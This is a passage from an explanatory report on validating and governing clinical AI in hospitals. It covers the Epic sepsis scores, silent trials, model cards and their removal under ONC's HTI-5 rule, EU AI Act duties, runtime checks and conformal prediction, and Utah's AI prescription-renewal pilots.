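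The developer confirmed the result in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a score that predicted a mix of health and cost. In their experiment, this reduced the bias by 84%, and they planned to build the improvement into a later version. They changed the outcome the model predicted, and a hospital can ask what that outcome is before buying a model.

Even a careful clinical definition can leave some of a model's errors uncounted. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the doctors and the model both missed a case, the study recorded the lack of an alert as correct. Having doctors review a sample of full patient records, including those of patients nobody treated for sepsis, would catch some of these cases but cost far more.

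### Past cases and sample size

The cheapest test is to run the system on the deployer's own past cases, whose outcomes staff know. The testers must give the system only the information that was available at the time. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. The doctor learns little from an alert after that point, but a careless test would count it as a success. Wong and colleagues therefore also tested the second version using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The test cases must also differ from those the hospital used to fine-tune the model.

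The precision of a sensitivity figure depends on the number of true cases. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*),

where *s* is the measured sensitivity and *n* the number of true cases. If a test finds 80% sensitivity from 50 true cases, the margin is about 11 percentage points either way, so the real figure could plausibly be 69% or 91%. With 400 true cases the margin is about 4 points. Halving it takes four times as many cases.

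At 2% prevalence, a hospital needs 20,000 admissions to collect 400 true cases. A hospital with 3,000 admissions a year would take nearly seven years, and by then its patients and the software would have changed. Small hospitals can pool their cases with similar hospitals, or accept a wide margin of error and set a more cautious condition for launch. Fine-tuning is even harder for small hospitals. Patel and colleagues note that Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters to adapt its second sepsis model to a site.

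### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases, but the people making the decisions can't see its outputs. This checks what a test on old records can't, such as whether laboratory results arrive in time. It also keeps the system from influencing the outcome used to judge it. If nurses see a sepsis alert, they may order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders count toward the usual definition of a sepsis case, so they can make the alert appear correct.

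Wong and colleagues could not avoid this risk. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on sepsis alerts for patient care, so the new version went live at once. The researchers found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis afterwards, which is reassuring but weaker evidence than a silent trial would have given.

PACS-AI is installed at six Canadian hospitals, and Kadoury and colleagues, who include its developers, describe how a model moves into use:

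1. The model arrives with ten benchmark examinations, and the hospital's installation must reproduce the developer's outputs on them. This catches faults like the software library problem.
2. The platform checks the hospital's image archive, usually every 60 seconds, picks out suitable examinations and runs the model on the hospital's own computers.
3. In silent mode it stores each output unseen, along with the input, the time and the model version.
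4. The team compares the outputs with a reference standard. Clinicians see them only after this step, and only if the model has a model card.

The best-tested model on the platform, CathEF, estimates how well the heart's left ventricle pumps from X-ray video of the coronary arteries. At two hospitals, it first ran without showing its results to clinicians, then began displaying them for clinical use. In 207 patients, its estimates were compared with an ultrasound scan done within seven days. Its AUROC was 0.84 for detecting reduced function and 0.90 for more severe reduction. Its results looked worse when the scan came more than two days later, perhaps because the heart had changed in the meantime.

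Running a system live also shows how often it produces no answer. Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, three models at the Montreal Heart Institute started 607 analyses and failed to complete 92 of them, or 15%. In every failed case, the examination lacked the type of images the model needed. A developer's test set would normally leave out such examinations.

Clinicians' opinions are a poor substitute for a reference standard. In Montreal, they approved 78% of the outputs they rated, but they rated only 15% of all reports and looked at flagged cases more often than routine ones. Only CathEF and one other model have completed prospective deployment on the platform, and Kadoury and colleagues don't report whether patients did better as a result.

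A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the outputs. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* therefore recommends simulating the workflow and introducing the system gradually, with a plan for withdrawing it. The hospital should also decide beforehand what the trial team will do if a hidden output points to a danger that the ward has missed. The patient could die if the team doesn't warn the ward, although a warning spoils the trial's data for that patient.

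### Subgroups, thresholds and a stopping rule

A system can perform acceptably overall and still fail for one group of patients. DeepRV, the other PACS-AI model in prospective use, assesses the heart's right ventricle. Its AUROC was 0.75 on patients from an outside hospital, but only 0.55 in severe heart attacks caused by a blocked right coronary artery. That is little better than chance, and the assessment matters a great deal for these patients because that artery usually supplies the right ventricle. Testers should therefore check performance by clinical group as well as by age, sex and ethnicity.

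Wong and colleagues found no sign that the second Epic model's AUROC was better or worse for any demographic group than the group's sepsis rate would suggest. This is useful but incomplete, because a group's AUROC only compares patients within that group. If a model scores everyone in a group too low by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but more of the group's sepsis cases fall below the hospital's alert threshold and are missed. Testers should therefore also compare each group's sensitivity at the threshold the hospital uses. This comparison is less informative for small groups. If a group accounts for 40 of 400 sepsis cases, the margin of error on its sensitivity is about 12 percentage points, so finding no difference is weak evidence that the model works equally well for that group.

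A threshold that works at one site may be wrong for another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on the second Epic model's 100-point scale, and Emory needed 37. The right threshold depends on the harm from a missed case and on how many alerts staff can handle. In the same study, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total considerably but did not make the remaining alerts more accurate. It is sensible to choose the threshold on past cases and confirm it in the silent trial, because any threshold looks best on the cases used to pick it.

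Before seeing the test results, the deployer should write down which ones would stop the launch. A hospital might decide not to go live if the lower end of the margin of error on sensitivity is below 70%, or if fewer than one alert in five is right. A score with 80% sensitivity would fail the first condition if tested on 50 true cases but pass it with 400. With 90% specificity and 2% prevalence, it would fail the second however many cases the hospital collected, because only about 14% of its alerts would be right. Once the hospital has paid for the system and trained its staff, someone can always argue that 14% is good enough, but with a written rule they at least have to explain why they changed their minds.

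### How many hospitals test

The US government has funded surveys that ask hospitals whether they evaluate predictive AI on their own data. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report these results for hospitals that use it:

| Evaluation | At least some models, 2023 | At least some models, 2024 | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 |
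|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after launch | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but a slightly wider group of hospitals. It found that 47% of them carried out all three checks on most or all of their models, while a third carried out none of the checks that widely.

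Independent hospitals test their models the least. In 2024, 41% of them tested most or all models for accuracy and 31% for bias, compared with 76% and 62% of hospitals that belong to a larger system. Their figure for accuracy fell from 44% in 2023, while the national figure rose. Government-owned hospitals and small remote ones also tested less than average. In *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025), Paige Nong, who led a study of the 2023 data, explains that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", often designed for patients unlike their own. The hospitals with the most reason to doubt a developer's figures are therefore among the least likely to check them. Shared tools may help. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes one from the American College of Radiology that lets departments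 evaluate models on their own data.

These figures probably overstate how well hospitals test their systems. About half of those invited responded, and the questionnaire doesn't define an adequate evaluation, so a quick look at 30 patients counts the same as a year-long silent trial. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital tested for accuracy.

In 2025, 61% of hospitals had generative AI in their electronic records, up from about 32% a year earlier, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The American Hospital Association first asked about local testing of generative tools in its questionnaire for that year (AHA, 2025), but Richwine and colleagues report only on adoption.

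### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, so it starts with the other Annex III duties on 2 December 2027. A public hospital would have to assess an emergency triage system, but not a sepsis score that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

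The deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific harms they may suffer;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The deployer must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and update the assessment when the facts change. If a data protection impact assessment already covers some of this, the deployer can build on it.

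A performance test of the Dutch childcare model could have measured how often it flagged correct applications from foreign parents. It would not have revealed that officials stopped payments as soon as the model selected a file, or that parents often couldn't find out what they had done wrong. Officials who honestly answered Article 27's questions about process, harm and complaints would have written down both facts before launch.

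The article does not replace local validation, because it sets no minimum accuracy and does not expressly require deployers to test a system on their own cases. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the developer, and the authority does not have to approve the result. Although recruitment is on the Annex III list, private employers that screen applicants with AI are exempt unless they provide public services.

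## Documenting what the system is for and how well it works

A hospital can test a system properly only if it knows what the system is supposed to do. A model card is a structured summary of a system's purpose, training data, tested performance and known limits. The developer writes it, and the deployer uses it to decide whether to buy the system and what to test first.

### What a usable card contains

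An entry on a model card is useful if the hospital's own data could show that it is false. "Performs well in diverse populations" fails this test because almost any result would fit it. The table gives a card for an invented sepsis score, with a vague version of each entry for comparison.

| Field | Vague entry | Entry that can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Version and funding | Latest release | Version 3.2, March 2026; the developer paid for all development and testing |
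| Output | Sepsis risk | Probability that sepsis will begin within 12 hours, updated every 15 minutes |
| Intended use | Supports sepsis care | Prompts a nurse to examine an adult on a general ward |
| Uses to avoid | Does not replace clinical judgement | Children, maternity and intensive care; deciding who gets a bed |
| Outcome predicted | Sepsis | Orders for cultures and antibiotics, plus signs of organ failure within 48 hours |
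| Training data | Large, diverse dataset | 210,000 admissions to four city hospitals, 2019–2023; no rural hospitals |
| Test data | Externally validated | 20,000 admissions to two other hospitals in 2025, of which 1,200 had sepsis |
| Performance | Over 90% accurate | At an alert threshold of 30%: sensitivity 70% (margin 3 points), specificity 90%, 31% of alerts right |
| Groups | Fair to all patients | Sensitivity 62% in patients over 80 (180 cases, margin 7 points) |
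| Known limits | Results may vary | No score until a blood count is available |
| Upkeep | Continuously monitored | Developer checks sensitivity every quarter and tells customers within ten days if it falls below 65% |

The claim "over 90% accurate" is nearly worthless, because a system can meet it without detecting a single case. In the developer's test, 18,800 of the 20,000 patients did not have sepsis, so a system that never raised an alert would have been 94% accurate. The invented score is only 89% accurate on the same patients, even though it catches 840 sepsis cases that a system with no alerts would miss.

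A hospital can also use the checkable entries to adjust the figures to its own patients. If only 2% of them develop sepsis, compared with 6% in the developer's test, the formula for positive predictive value shows that about one alert in eight would be correct, rather than the 31% on the card.

The most useful entry on a model card for the first Epic sepsis model would have been the outcome it was trained to predict. Its definition of sepsis was based on billing codes, which would have given hospitals a reason to doubt the model before they installed it. A card doesn't replace local validation, because it could not have shown how badly the model would perform on the University of Michigan's patients.

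### The American requirement and its removal

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, sets the criteria for certifying electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, and 96% of them had it in 2021. ONC's criteria can therefore affect almost every American hospital.

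ONC issued the HTI-1 rule in January 2024, and it took effect on 11 March 2024, according to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* page. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes", in effect a compulsory model card. These included the tool's output, intended use, out-of-scope uses, and training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the later repeal, adds funding, known risks, validation, performance and monitoring. Developers also had to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied.

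ONC proposed removing these duties in December 2025 and published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. The rule cuts 14 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The decision support criterion is one of the seven. ONC deleted its paragraphs on source attributes and risk management, along with the developer's duty to keep both up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

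ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, sets the general effective date at 60 days after publication. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on the rule, gives that date as 28 December 2026. Three of the rule's amending instructions do not take effect until 1 January 2027. The model card requirement is therefore still in the regulations in early December 2026, with about three weeks left.

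### Who reads a model card

ONC gave its reasons in the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025). Developers had told it that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use source attributes while treating patients. ONC had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one. In 2024 it had estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose better sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. It now concluded that such benefits were not appearing. It also agreed with developers that makers of certified record software had duties that other companies selling similar tools did not.

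According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC also argued in the final rule that compliance costs discouraged investment. It considered algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of commenters had opposed the removal. Some replied that a card's real readers are the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams.

ONC is probably right about clinicians, since a nurse responding to an alert needs to examine the patient, not read about the software's training data. But the evidence ONC cites is a letter from the EHR Association, whose members make health record software and paid for the cards. The association sent the letter in April 2025, less than four months after the duty began. The EHR Association (2026) has since welcomed ONC's adoption of several of its recommendations.

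Hospitals rarely publish their purchasing files, so the lack of public evidence about administrators proves little. Some administrators seem to have used the attributes. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a governance guide for academic medical centres, requires them when a hospital considers a new clinical AI tool. It reports that the duty led several major centres to adopt model cards.

The commenters' argument is therefore convincing for large teaching hospitals but weaker for small independent ones, which test their models the least and may have nobody whose job is to read a card. Even where the right people read the cards, they may not make better decisions, and ONC had found no published research showing that source attributes improved how hospitals chose or used AI.

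The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings, the present value of $108.1 million a year forever, covers the whole rule, not just model cards. ONC had estimated almost the same savings, $1.53 billion, when it proposed to cut 34 criteria instead of 14. Either the 20 criteria it decided to keep cost developers very little, or the estimation method changed. The savings and the earlier $3 billion benefit are both forecasts, so we can't tell from either whether the cards were worth their cost.

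ONC treated security differently. It had proposed removing all 13 privacy and security criteria but kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed (2026) reports in an investment newsletter, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, that small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to get such features by contract. These providers have no more power to get a model card by contract. Gayed distinguishes security, which buyers can't easily verify for themselves, from a developer's explanation of its AI, which in Gayed's view can be left to the market. But a hospital can't easily verify a developer's training data either.

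The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, but it is as much a reason to extend the duty to other companies as to abolish it. ONC says it lacks the legal power to regulate all similar tools in the same way.

### What the FDA's public summaries leave out

ONC's argument about other regulators holds only if those regulators provide the information the cards did. The FDA does not review software outside its definition of a medical device. The discrimination rule targets unequal treatment, so it would not expose a sepsis score that misses most cases at the same rate in every group.

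The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it authorises. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examines the summaries of 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023 and counts how many contained each item.

| Item | Share of summaries that report it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53% |
| Sample size | 47% |
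| Sensitivity | 24% |
| Specificity | 22% |
| Number of test sites | 18% |
| Bias assessment | 9% |
| Positive predictive value | 6% |
| Demographics of the people studied | 4% |
| Patient outcomes | Under 1% |

Among the summaries that reported a sample size, the median was 300 people. If 10% of those people had the condition, a sensitivity of 80% would be based on only 30 cases and have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Developers can reduce this margin by including more people with the condition, but a buyer needs to know whether they did.

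The approval route explains some of these gaps. About 97% of the devices came through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and doesn't have to supply independent clinical evidence for every new device. The share of summaries with a bias assessment rose from 3% before 2021 to 19% afterwards, but the share with safety test results fell from 37% to 13%.

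Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, examined 519 more recent summaries, from 2021 to 2025, for evidence on six principles: fairness, universality (whether the system works in other settings), traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. No summary had evidence on all six, and 24.7% had evidence on none. Robustness was covered most often, in 57.6% of summaries. Only 25% contained evidence on fairness, such as results for separate groups of patients, although this share rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025.

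These percentages overstate how much evidence the summaries contain. Salih and colleagues started with 1,105 summaries and excluded 586 because they contained no evidence relevant to the criteria. Counting these as having no evidence raises the share with none from about a quarter to 65% and lowers the share with evidence on fairness to 12%.

Another census, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only three of the devices authorised up to December 2025 had been tested on patient outcomes. Developers' other public documents don't reliably fill the gaps. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products, which earned between 6.4% and 60.9% of the available points. The documents for all 14 described the system's inputs and outputs, but only five products' documents disclosed where the training data came from.

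A sparse summary doesn't prove that the FDA's review was poor, because the agency's reviewers also see confidential files. But a hospital's purchasing team has to choose between two products without seeing those files.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to write two sets of documents for different readers. Article 11 covers technical documentation, which lets national authorities and notified bodies check whether the system complies with the Act. The developer must complete it before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including:

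- the intended purpose, version and user interface;
- the main design choices, the assumptions behind them and what the system optimises for;
- the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data;
- the test methods, data and results, with reports that the people responsible have dated and signed;
- expected accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups on whom the developer intends the system to be used;
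- foreseeable risks, human oversight measures and the plan for monitoring after launch.

Small companies may provide this information in a simplified form. The requirement to describe what the system optimises for could have exposed the flaw in the health score that predicted spending instead of illness.

Deployers have no general right to see this file, and the developer does not have to publish it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) uses Annex IV as a baseline for scoring public documentation, which is a stricter standard of openness than the Act sets.

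Under Article 13, the deployer receives instructions for use, which must be concise, complete, correct and clear. They must state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the measure used, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and known risks from proper use or foreseeable misuse. They must also explain the human oversight measures, maintenance and any changes the developer has planned. Where relevant, they describe how the deployer can collect and interpret the system's logs.

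The Act requires two of the most useful items, performance for specific groups and information about the training data, only "when appropriate". A developer could argue that group results are not appropriate because it tested too few people in each group. The hospital would then lack figures for the groups it has most reason to worry about. A regulator should be sceptical of that argument, but may not consider it until long after the hospital has had to decide whether to buy the system.

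Article 13 requires much of the same information as HTI-1, but it applies to all kinds of high-risk systems, including those used for credit and hiring. It doesn't take effect until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Because of the exemption for systems already on the market, a hospital that buys an older diagnostic system may never receive Article 13 instructions, only those that medical device law already requires.

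### What to demand by contract

Where no law requires disclosure, the deployer can make it a condition of purchase. Nonalgorithmic recommends that American hospitals write the 31 source attributes into their contracts and ask for them again at every model update. A stronger contract would include:

- a completed model card whose accuracy the developer guarantees;
- test results for each relevant group at the alert threshold the hospital plans to use, with the number of cases;
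- a revised card before each update, early enough for the hospital to test the new version;
- permission to run a silent trial before the main payment is due, and to share the results with other hospitals;
- the developer's monitoring results, and prompt notice of any fault it finds;
- the right to end the contract without penalty if local performance falls below an agreed level.

Lenders and employers can ask for the same things, with results for groups of applicants instead of patients.

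The difference between vague and checkable entries matters even more in a contract. A hospital could hardly prove that a developer had broken a promise of "industry-leading accuracy", but a local test could show a breach if the developer had guaranteed 70% sensitivity for a defined outcome at a defined threshold. Developers will reasonably object that they can't guarantee a result on patients they have never seen. To settle this, the developer can guarantee that the card correctly reports the developer's own tests, and the contract can let the hospital leave if the local results are poor.

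The developer has already had to compile the source attributes for existing tools in certified record software, so it can't plausibly claim that supplying them would be expensive. Hospitals should save copies of the attributes before 28 December, since later software updates may remove the screens that display them.

A large supplier may still refuse to negotiate with a small hospital. The hospital can try to buy through a purchasing group, or ask a larger hospital that uses the same system to share its card and test results. If it can't get the information either way, it can leave the predictive tool switched off.

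## Limiting what the system may do while it runs

A model card may state that a sepsis score is unsuitable for children, but the score will still appear on a child's record unless the software blocks it. Runtime controls enforce such limits in each case. They determine whether the system receives the case, whether it answers, whether anyone sees the answer, and who takes over if the system doesn't answer.

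### Checks before the system answers

An eligibility check tests whether the case fits the system's intended use, based on details such as the patient's age, the ward and the type of request. An input check then flags data that are missing, out of date, in the wrong units or from the wrong patient. If a nurse enters a child's weight in pounds where the software expects kilograms, the model may calculate more than twice the correct dose, with no indication of uncertainty. Ordinary code can catch most such mistakes by comparing the new weight with the last recorded one.

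These checks stop more cases than a buyer might expect. In Montreal, 15% of the heart imaging analyses failed. A nurse could easily read a blank field as low risk, so the screen should show that there is no score and explain why. The ward also needs another way to check those patients.

### Abstention

A system can also accept a case but abstain from answering and refer it to a person if its confidence falls below a threshold the deployer sets.

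Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 80 wrong, an error rate of 8%. The deployer refers the 200 cases it is least certain about to staff, and these include 56 of the errors. The system now answers 800 cases and gets 24 wrong, or 3%.

That improvement takes staff time. At ten minutes each, the 200 referred cases take about 33 hours, and the system would have got 144 of them right. The total number of errors also depends on how well staff handle the referred cases. If they get 20 wrong, the total falls from 80 to 44, but if they get 56 wrong, it stays at 80.

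A deployer can check whether the confidence score is useful by comparing it with random referral. Referring 200 cases at random would remove about 16 errors and leave the error rate at 8%, so a score that removes 20 is barely useful. The 24 remaining errors also deserve attention because the system made them with confidence, and catching them would require referring many more cases.

Confidence is harder to measure in a language model. Developers can prompt the model to rate its confidence, or put the same question to it several times and check whether the answers agree. A model that has learned something false may repeat it every time, so agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy. The deployer should test any confidence measure on local cases, just as it would test the answers.

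### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for setting the threshold so that the error rate has a mathematical guarantee. Instead of a single answer, the system gives a set of possible answers, and the set includes the right one at a rate chosen in advance. With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error rate, it works like this:

1. Collect 99 cases with known diagnoses that the developer did not use to train the model.
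2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Say that the 90th smallest score is 0.85.
5. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis whose score is 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

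If the model gives a new patient a 60% probability of pneumonia, 25% of heart failure, 10% of a blood clot in the lung and 5% of something else, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. A deployer might let the system answer only when the set contains one diagnosis and refer all other cases.

This works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the new score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. The 90% chance holds even for a poor model, but such a model will produce large sets and refer nearly everyone.

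The guarantee is an average over all patients, so coverage can be lower for some groups. If 900 of 1,000 patients belong to a group with 92% coverage and the other 100 to a group with 72%, the overall figure is still 90%. A deployer can calibrate each group separately if it has enough cases from each.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to the cases the system answers alone. Suppose the system gives a single diagnosis for 600 of 1,000 patients. The method allows about 100 misses overall, and all of them could fall among those 600, making about 17% of the single diagnoses wrong. A deployer who wants an error rate for unreviewed answers has to measure it on those answers.

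The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. A new scanner, a different hospital or a winter with a new virus can break it, and the method does not detect when this happens. The 90% is also an average over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn. With a single sample of only 99 cases, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. A thousand cases would narrow that range to about two percentage points either side of 90%.

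### Checks on generative tools

A conventional model chooses from a fixed list of outputs, but a language model can write anything, so its output needs more checks. One approach is to have the software search a library the hospital has chosen, such as its own treatment guidelines, and require the model to base its answer on the passages retrieved. This makes the model less likely to invent information, but it can still misread a passage or apply an adult guideline to a child.

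A stricter version removes free text from the decision. Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments in Utah, says its system can only choose from preapproved treatments, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). The permitted products are creams and gels, which limits the harm a mistaken prescription can do, though the system can still misdiagnose the skin condition.

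When a tool summarises patients' records, each summary should be checked against the record. Checking software splits the summary into separate claims, searches the record for the relevant passage, and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or not found. This catches an invented allergy but not a real one that the summary leaves out, because every sentence in the summary may still be true. Omissions need a separate check, such as confirming that every recorded allergy appears in the summary.

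Hard rules can block the most dangerous outputs. Patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them, so the software should block any daily order for arthritis, whatever the model's reasoning. The rule should be in ordinary code outside the model, where a cleverly worded request can't change it. But a rule that is too broad can also block correct orders. Some cancer treatments use methotrexate on consecutive days, and a rule that ignored the diagnosis would block them.

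The tool should refuse requests outside its purpose and direct the person to someone who can help. Some developers also use a second language model to review the first one's output. The second model may make the same mistakes, especially if both were trained on similar data, so a deployer should test whether it catches planted errors.

Any such check has two error rates, the share of bad drafts it misses and the share of sound drafts it blocks, and a vendor may advertise only one. A low miss rate is not enough, because a checker that blocked every draft would miss no errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and a checker blocks 80% of those and 4% of the sound drafts. It blocks 40 bad drafts and 38 sound ones. The error rate among the drafts that pass falls from 5% to about 1%, but staff will find that nearly half of the blocked drafts were sound, and may get into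 the habit of overriding the checker.

### Handing over and switching off

An escalation rule should specify who receives the case, how quickly they must respond, and what happens to the patient in the meantime. Without the last part, a cautious system can harm patients by delaying their care. For example, if the software sends a refill request to a queue that nobody reads until Monday, a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets on Friday may go the whole weekend without them.

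Deployers also need a way to stop the whole system, or one part of it, such as a single drug or the latest software version. Staff on duty should be able to do this without waiting for the developer. Utah's rules for its acne and physiotherapy pilots are a useful model. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a severe adverse event or critical failure must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing everything.

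The fallback needs enough physicians to check every prescription. If they normally check a tenth, the work immediately takes ten times the hours. Hospitals can come to rely on a system faster than they expect, as those in the Epic study did with sepsis alerts. The only convincing test of a fallback is to switch the system off for a planned shift and count the delays and missed cases.

### Utah's prescription renewal pilot

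In January 2026, the company Doctronic launched an AI system in Utah that renews existing prescriptions. The launch is a test of how far a deployer can loosen these controls as evidence accumulates. A state law allows officials to suspend particular state rules for a company for up to 12 months, with extensions. Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

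A request passes through these controls:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the label or pill bottle. If the system can't match the name or read the prescription, it declines and gives an email address for technical support.
2. The system searches Surescripts, a prescription database, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.
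3. It asks the patient about benefits, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates. Complex cases, conflicting information and signs of a complication all go to a physician.
5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point.

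The system can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It works from a list of about 190 medicines, which includes blood thinners and diabetes drugs but no injectables. The state later removed two medicines from the list, butalbital (a barbiturate used for headaches) and flecainide (for irregular heartbeat). An approved list therefore needs revision after launch, even when several clinicians have reviewed it beforehand.

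Other companies have since joined under similar arrangements. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that Legion Health's system renews psychiatric prescriptions but immediately hands the patient over to a clinician in cases of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* gives the pass marks the system must meet.

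| Pilot | Physicians check every case before issue | Physicians check every case afterwards | Later checks | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | Measured, but no figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random samples and audits after incidents | Over 98%, then over 99% |
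| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients | Regular samples | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

The change to Doctronic's first stage was sensible, because 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets reveal little about renewing antidepressants. Published accounts differ on some details. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case. For Nolla Health, the state's guidance requires two physicians to approve each early prescription, while ASCO AI in Oncology mentions one.

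Staged checks catch common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, the first 250 have a 78% chance of including none, and the first 1,250 have a 29% chance. A system that then handled 100,000 renewals a year would issue about 100 dangerous ones, and a 5–10% sample would include only five to ten of them. An agreement rate also gives trivial and fatal disagreements equal weight, so Nolla Health's separate condition on hard stops is the better safeguard.

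### Results and criticism

The state published results for Doctronic's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations too cautious. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the figures look like this:

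| | Physician: could be renewed | Physician: needed more information or review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| System escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The first physician judged that 258 requests needed escalation, and the system escalated 193 of them (about 75%). It also held up 87 of the 742 requests that did not need escalation (12%). A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals and often sided with the system. Fierce Healthcare reports that 97% of the recommendations had approval from at least one physician. By that measure, the system escalated about 90% of the cases that needed it.

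The higher figure overstates agreement. The second physician reviewed just the renewals the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also judged each case on the information the system had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem its questions had not covered.

The state has since started an independent evaluation. Its slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agree with the system as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but it also means that physicians' agreement is an imprecise standard. None of these figures shows whether patients were harmed.

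The safety record so far is reassuring but short. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state considered harm to ordinary users unlikely and pointed to the hard stops on controlled substances. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

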